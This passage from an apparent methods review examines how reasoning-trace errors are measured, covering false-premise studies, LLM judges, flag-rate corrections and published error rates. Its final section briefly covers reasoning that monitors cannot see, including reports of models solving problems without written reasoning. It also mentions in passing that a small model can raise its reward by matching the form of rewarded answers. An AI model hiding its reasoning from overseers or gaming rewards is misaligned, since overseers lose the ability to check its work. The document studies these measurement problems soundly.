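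The model corrected all three false statements in all five answers for only 92 of 863 such questions (10.7%). For 484 questions, at least four of the five answers did not correct all three. The researchers also collected 439 questions without false premises that the model consistently answered wrongly. When asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced, the model gave RFC 3866 a false title and quoted a web page that it had not looked up.

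GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, split the traces into claims and marked the false ones. It then recorded whether the model had accepted each false claim, replaced it with a new version, or rejected it without replacing it.

| Source of the false claims | Average per trace | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planted in the question | 2.95 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| added by the model to the same traces | 5.25 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
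| added by the model when the question had no false premise | 6.73 | 46% | 42% | 13% |

The model corrected or rejected 74% of the planted claims but only 44% of the false claims it had added to the same traces. This gap is another reason to doubt that success with planted errors carries over to natural ones. Most of the false claims were the model's own, so planting a premise does not remove the need for a judge.

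Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors. Traces from the 439 questions averaged 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in a control group with correct answers. But the control group had open-ended "why" questions, while many of the 439 were about details such as dates and document numbers. Questions about poorly remembered details could cause both more errors and more reflection.

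The researchers then tested whether correcting an error at its origin would fix the final answer. In 40 faulty traces, OpenAI's o3 model found the first false statement, and people checked its choice. The researchers inserted a correction before, at or after that point, deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections but reversed the error in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier corrections had more effect on the later reasoning.

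This low success rate does not prove that models ignore corrections. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version wrote the continuations and may have lacked other facts it needed. A single correction also left any other false premises in the question uncorrected.

Existing detectors mostly did badly. Five of the seven had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.53, close to or below chance. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, reached 0.71. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to questions about each claim and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.85 but could take two hours to check about 1,000 tokens. On the questions without false premises, methods based on consistency had an accuracy of only 42.9%, according to the paper. The researchers had selected those questions because the model repeated its wrong answers, which such methods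 tend to miss.

### Asking about the same fact on its own

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested whether models make errors about things they know. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then sorted the errors:

1. It compared each final answer with the standard solution and set aside the traces with correct answers.
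2. In each remaining trace, it chose the earliest sentence that directly led the reasoning astray.
3. It classified that sentence as either a conflict with the context, such as a misquoted length, or a factual error.
4. It rewrote each factual error as a self-contained question, which the small model answered without seeing the trace.

For example, a trace might claim that if a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11. The new question would give the two equations and ask for a² + b², whose correct value is 13. If the small model now answers correctly, the paper calls the original mistake a "context-sensitive factual hallucination"; otherwise, it counts the mistake as a knowledge gap.

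| Errors by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Traces | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| factual, but correct when asked alone | 569 | 68% |
| factual, and also wrong when asked alone | 95 | 11% |
| conflict with the context | 178 | 21% |

Hu and colleagues describe the first share as nearly 70% and conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model. But the instructions define a factual error narrowly, as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, so the result provides little evidence about invented birthplaces or dates.

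The sample also leaves out false statements that did not affect the result and all errors in traces with correct answers, like those in the physics study.

The paper treats the larger model's verdicts as correct and reports no human check of them. When GPT-OSS-120B sorted the same traces, the share of errors about facts the small model got right when asked alone fell from 68% to 59%. This was still the largest category, but the two judges could have reached similar totals while choosing different sentences.

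The standalone question may also be easier because it states every condition the model needs and lets the model devote all its reasoning to a single result. In a long solution, the model has to find the relevant conditions and decide what to calculate.

Even if the two tasks were equally hard, chance could explain much of the result. A model with a 1% chance of making a random slip at each of 40 steps would make an error in about 33% of its solutions, which is close to the 33.7% of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct got wrong. When asked about the same steps again, it would answer 99% correctly, even though nothing in the context had misled it. To rule this out, researchers could have the model rewrite the faulty step several times from the same preceding text. If it usually repeated the error there but not when asked about that step alone, the context would be the likely cause.

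The paper does provide separate evidence that context can mislead these models. The researchers had the larger model add irrelevant, misleading conditions to problems without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on grade-school problems and from 78.0% to 71.2% on MATH-500. But a model's own earlier steps may be less distracting than text written to mislead it.

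Re-asking could also detect errors by flagging any step that disagrees with the model's standalone answer. It would have caught at least 569 of the 664 factual errors (86%), because the model answered correctly when asked for those facts alone. But the larger model had already located the errors using the standard solution. The experiment did not re-ask correct steps, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

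## From detector output to an error rate

A judge's flag rate, the share of traces it flags, can differ from the share that contain errors because some flags are false alarms and the judge misses some real errors. For the 237 physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, the labels show that 107 (45%) contained an error. The eight judges flagged anywhere from 23% to 95% of the traces.

A researcher without labels could therefore have published almost any error rate, depending on which of these judges they used. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 44.7% of the traces, which almost exactly matched the true share of faulty traces, but only by accident. It missed about 25 faulty traces and wrongly flagged about 23 clean ones, so the mistakes nearly cancelled out. On a set where only 10% of the traces contained an error, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 24%.

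Flag rates also depend on the cut-off for counting a trace as flagged. These judges rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that a trace contained an error, so moving the cut-off can raise or lower the rate.

### Correcting the flag rate

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, one can work back from the flag rate to the true rate. The flags consist of the faulty traces that the judge catches and the clean traces that it flags by mistake:

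flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a sensitivity of 0.769 and a specificity of 0.822, the result is:

(0.447 + 0.822 − 1) / (0.769 + 0.822 − 1) = 0.269 / 0.591 = 0.455

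DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the traces, with a sensitivity of 0.972 and a specificity of 0.078. The formula gives an error rate of 0.023 / 0.050 = 0.46, so it seems to give a usable estimate even when the judge flags nearly everything.

However, this agreement with the true 45% is guaranteed, because the sensitivity, specificity and flag rate all come from the same 237 traces and the formula only reverses the arithmetic that connects them. It gives 45% or 46% for the other six judges too.

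In practice, a researcher would estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled set and measure the flag rate on new, unlabelled traces. The sensitivity and specificity would then be slightly off, and the table shows the effect of a 0.02 error in specificity.

| Judge | True rate if specificity is 0.02 lower | As measured | True rate if specificity is 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
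| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

For DeepSeek, a difference of 0.02 means fewer than three of the 130 clean traces, yet it can move the estimate from 46% to 61% or 10% because the denominator is small. DeepSeek would flag 92.2% of traces in a set with no errors and 97.2% in a set where every trace had one. The full range of error rates, from 0% to 100%, therefore covers only five points in the flag rate, so a one-point mistake in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 20 points. Gemini's flag rate can range from 17.8% to 76.9%, so a one-point mistake shifts its estimate by only 1.7 points.

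The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy is a good guide to whether a judge can be used to estimate rates. DeepSeek has the highest sensitivity of the eight judges, but sensitivity alone is a bad guide to whether it can be used this way.

The formula can also return impossible values. If DeepSeek flagged 90% of a new set, the estimated error rate would be −44%. A negative result means that chance has distorted the flag rate or that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower on the new traces than on the labelled ones.

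Even a good judge gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose Gemini flagged 44.7% of 237 new physics traces. Allowing for sampling error in both the new and the labelled traces, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 32% to 59%. Experts who labelled the same number of traces without mistakes would get an interval of about 39% to 51%. Both calculations treat the traces as independent, but in the physics set three traces share each question, so the real intervals would be wider.

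### When the judge's accuracy does not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new traces as on the labelled ones. That assumption fails even within the physics set, where the average judge caught about 65% of the faulty traces with wrong answers but only about 52% of those with correct answers.

The true error rate among the 154 traces with correct answers is 16%, but the average judge flags about 37% of them. Correcting the flagged rate with the average sensitivity for the whole set (0.619) and the average specificity (0.655) gives 10%. Using the sensitivity for correct-answer traces instead gives 16%. The first estimate is too low by more than a third, even though the subject, questions and judges are the same.

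A safer method is to have people check a random sample of the new traces themselves, including some that the judge passed:

true rate = flag rate × share of flags that are justified + (1 − flag rate) × share of passed traces with an error

Both shares come from the traces under study, so the estimate doesn't assume that rates from another dataset apply. The second term is easy to neglect because reviewers naturally look at what the detector flagged. For example, the manual review in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* covered only flagged solutions. Such a review can correct for false flags, but estimating how many errors the judge missed requires a similar check of the solutions it passed.

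### False alarms and trace length

Many detectors check one step at a time and flag the whole trace if they flag any step. If a detector wrongly flags each correct step with probability a, and these false alarms are independent, the chance that it flags an error-free trace of n steps is:

1 − (1 − a)^n

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of steps, it has a 10% chance of flagging a clean trace of 10 steps. The chance rises to 39% at 50 steps and 99% at 456 steps, the average for QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. To flag only 5% of clean traces, the detector could wrongly flag only about one step in 1,000 for 50-step traces and one in 9,000 for 456-step traces.

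Longer traces therefore look worse even when they contain no more errors. If one model solves problems in 10 steps and another takes 50, and neither makes a mistake, this detector would report error rates of 10% and 39%. The same problem affects comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones.

False alarms can also make a detector look more sensitive than it is. A detector that never recognised a real error would still flag 39% of faulty 50-step traces because of false alarms on correct steps. Scoring whether the detector flags the right step would reveal this, and so would its specificity of 0.61. Sensitivity and specificity would then sum to 1, so the denominator of the correction would be zero and no estimate would be possible.

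Yeadon and colleagues measured how false alarms accumulate by showing each judge one step at a time. Specificity for whole traces, the share of clean traces that a judge did not flag, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5. The faulty traces had a median of 10 to 12.5 steps. If the clean traces had about 11, Fable 5 raised roughly one false alarm per 300 steps. That rate is low, but at 456 steps per trace, it would still lead Fable 5 to flag three-quarters of clean traces.

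False alarms are not independent in practice, so a detector usually flags fewer clean traces than the formula predicts. A judge that misreads a symbol may flag every step that uses it, which puts ten false alarms in one trace rather than one in each of ten traces. In *When the Chain Breaks*, 44% of the false alarms had spread from an earlier flag. Specificity therefore has to be measured on clean traces of the right length, which are hard to obtain because somebody has to read all 456 steps to confirm that a trace is clean.

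### Published rates side by side

The next table puts the main published rates together. The last column describes what happens to an error that the same trace later withdraws.

| Study | Rate and unit | Task | Selection of traces | Checker | Retracted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 45% of all traces; 16% of those with correct answers | hard physics questions | one solution per question from each of three models | physicists, debating models and the lead author | counted |
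| Zheng and colleagues | 3.5% to 51.8% of correct-answer solutions, by difficulty | school to Olympiad mathematics | balanced by final answer, disputed solutions dropped | three to five experts | counted |
| Guo and colleagues | 50% of correct-answer solutions | competition mathematics | all correct answers from two models | graduate students | solution judged as a whole |
| *Reasoning Jury* | 33% of correct-answer solutions | competition mathematics | all correct answers from one model | a panel of four models | any listed defect counts |
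| Lin and colleagues | 27% of correct-answer solutions, 20% after step-reward training | competition mathematics | correct answers from one model | one model | first flagged error counts |
| Pham and colleagues | 29% to 49% of steps, by dataset | questions about supplied documents | traces on which model judges disagreed | people | counted |
| Jacovi and colleagues | about 18% of factual steps | questions answered without documents | random questions from four test sets | people with Wikipedia, then a recheck of 40 steps | each step labelled separately |
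| Atmakuru and Goyal | 27% to 55% of sentences | trivia and questions about stories | correct answers to questions near the edge of the model's knowledge | one model | counted |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 10% of claims in solved puzzles, 22% in failed ones | one kind of logic puzzle | 45 traces from three models | a program, after models extract the claims | counted, except for suppositions |
| Hu and colleagues | 68% of errors | mathematics | wrong answers only | one model | excluded |

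The last row gives the share of errors that concern something the model gets right when asked separately. This share is easy to misquote as an error rate, but a model could make very few errors and still score 68%.

Comparisons within a row are the safest. The figures from Zheng and colleagues come from one team of annotators using one set of rules, so the rise from 3.5% to 51.8% is good evidence that a larger share of correct answers involve faulty reasoning as problems get harder.

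A comparison of a model before and after training can be biased even when the same judge scores both versions. If training makes the model's solutions tidier, the judge may raise fewer false alarms on them, which could account for part of the fall from 27% to 20% in the study by Lin and colleagues.

Of the figures in different rows, the physics figure of 16% and the ProcessBench figures are the most comparable. Both are shares of correct-answer solutions, both count the first false step, and neither depends on a single model's verdict. The physics questions were very hard, yet 16% is below the 18.8% for small and mid-sized models from 2024 on MATH problems. Newer models may well be more careful, but we cannot tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from better models, because the subjects differ, the physicists did not count a missing justification as an error, and the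 ProcessBench team dropped the solutions on which its annotators could not agree.

If the judge found every real error, false alarms on about a tenth of the sound solutions would explain the whole gap between Lin and colleagues' 27.3% and the 18.8% for MATH problems in ProcessBench. The 50% from Guo and colleagues reflects a stricter standard, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

Error rates can look similar when one is measured per trace and the other per step, even if the underlying rates differ greatly. In the physics study, 45% of traces contained an error, and in GRACE, 44% of steps on one of the multi-hop datasets were unfaithful. If the physics traces had about 11 steps each and their errors were independent, only about 5% of their steps would contain an error. GRACE's rate per step would then be about eight times as high, before allowing for its choice of disputed traces.

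The two studies of recalled facts are also hard to compare. Jacovi and colleagues drew random questions and had people consult Wikipedia. Atmakuru and Goyal kept questions that the model sometimes got wrong, and for trivia they relied on a language model's memory. Averaging the two results therefore wouldn't show how often models misstate facts while reasoning.

Yu and colleagues list four causes of apparent disagreement between studies of hallucination. The first is the amount of detail, because a longer output contains more claims to check. The second is willingness to answer, because a model that declines hard questions avoids the errors it would have made on them. The other two are what the evaluator can see and the version and training of the model being tested. A study could report all four in a few lines. The number of declined questions is probably the easiest to forget, because a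 declined question often leaves nothing to label.

### What the rates say about training

The same difficulties make it hard to tell whether training a model to reason better makes it less reliable about facts. If a reasoning model has a higher error rate than an ordinary one, the cause may be its reasoning training, its longer output or different data.

Yu and colleagues set out what a convincing comparison would need. One specified change must improve reasoning by more than a margin δR and reduce factual reliability by more than a margin δF, with both margins chosen before the test:

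ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

ΔR and ΔF are the differences in R and F between the model with the change and the same model without it. Both versions must be tested with the same questions and evaluators. If the change is a training method, both must also start from the same base model, and the rest of their training must be the same. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to rule out chance as the explanation for either difference.

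The researchers applied this test to 58 sources, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches. None passed, even when the researchers dropped the requirements about margins and uncertainty, because the comparisons did not isolate one change or did not measure both outcomes.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025) compares 12 pairs of systems. The four reasoning models trained first on worked examples and then with rewards all improved on both sets of factual questions, while the three trained with rewards alone all got worse on TriviaQA. The two groups also differed in training data, rewards and optimisation method, any of which could explain the results, so the comparison doesn't show that worked examples protect against false claims.

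Gekhman and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing traces from the same model. However, the model produced the false facts on its own, so difficult questions could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answers. Other studies gave a fixed model more time to think and found that hallucinations rose and fell irregularly, partly because the model became more or less willing to answer.

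GRACE comes closer to the test than any of these. When Pham and colleagues rewarded their smallest model for the answer alone, its answers improved, but two judges rated its reasoning as less faithful to the documents. Both sides of the comparison used the same base model, questions and judges. The review's main reference list does not include GRACE, so the review's conclusion may not reflect this result.

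There are several reasons not to count it as a pass:

- The answer score is also the reward, so the experiment has no separate measure of reasoning ability. A small model can raise its score by learning what form of answer earns the reward.
- The experiment measures whether steps follow from the documents, which is not the same as reliability about facts.
- The judges are imperfect. Qwen3.5-27B, which recorded the fall of 4.1 points, had an F1 of 74.6 against GRACE's human labels.
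- The result varies with size, since the fall was smaller in the largest model and absent in the middle-sized one.

The correction formula helps with the third reason. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, its flag rate changes by less than the true rate does, so the real fall in faithfulness would be larger than 4.1 points. But if about 70% of the steps were really faithful, a six-point drop in the judge's specificity would produce the same figures even if the reasoning hadn't changed. Only human labels on samples from before and after training could distinguish the two explanations, ideally with several training runs at each size.

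The GRACE result gives reason to suspect that rewarding only answers can make a small model's reasoning less faithful to its sources. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both scores in the same model, so the result does not establish a general conflict between reasoning and accuracy. The review does not show that reasoning training is harmless either, since Yu and colleagues say that failing their test leaves the question unresolved.

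### Reasoning that nobody can check

Every rate in the table describes text that somebody could read. Yu and colleagues point out that a provider may disclose the full trace, a summary or neither, and they illustrate the difference with the remainder problem from their first worked case. A reader of the full trace can find the first wrong remainder and follow it to the wrong answer. A summary invented for the example mentions only modular arithmetic and the result, so its reader cannot see where the error began. A reader given only the answer cannot check whether it agrees with the working. In all three cases, anyone can still redo the calculation and find that the answer is wrong.

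When a provider hides the trace, evaluators can still measure errors in the answer but not in the reasoning. Counting those unknown errors as zero would make the most secretive provider look the most accurate. Summaries bias the count more subtly because they often leave out false starts, so retracted errors go uncounted even though no one decided to excuse them. A summary may also introduce new errors.

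Asking a model to show its work does not solve this. The numbered physics solutions, for example, may leave out some of what the models worked out beforehand. Newer models can also solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing any reasoning. In tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).
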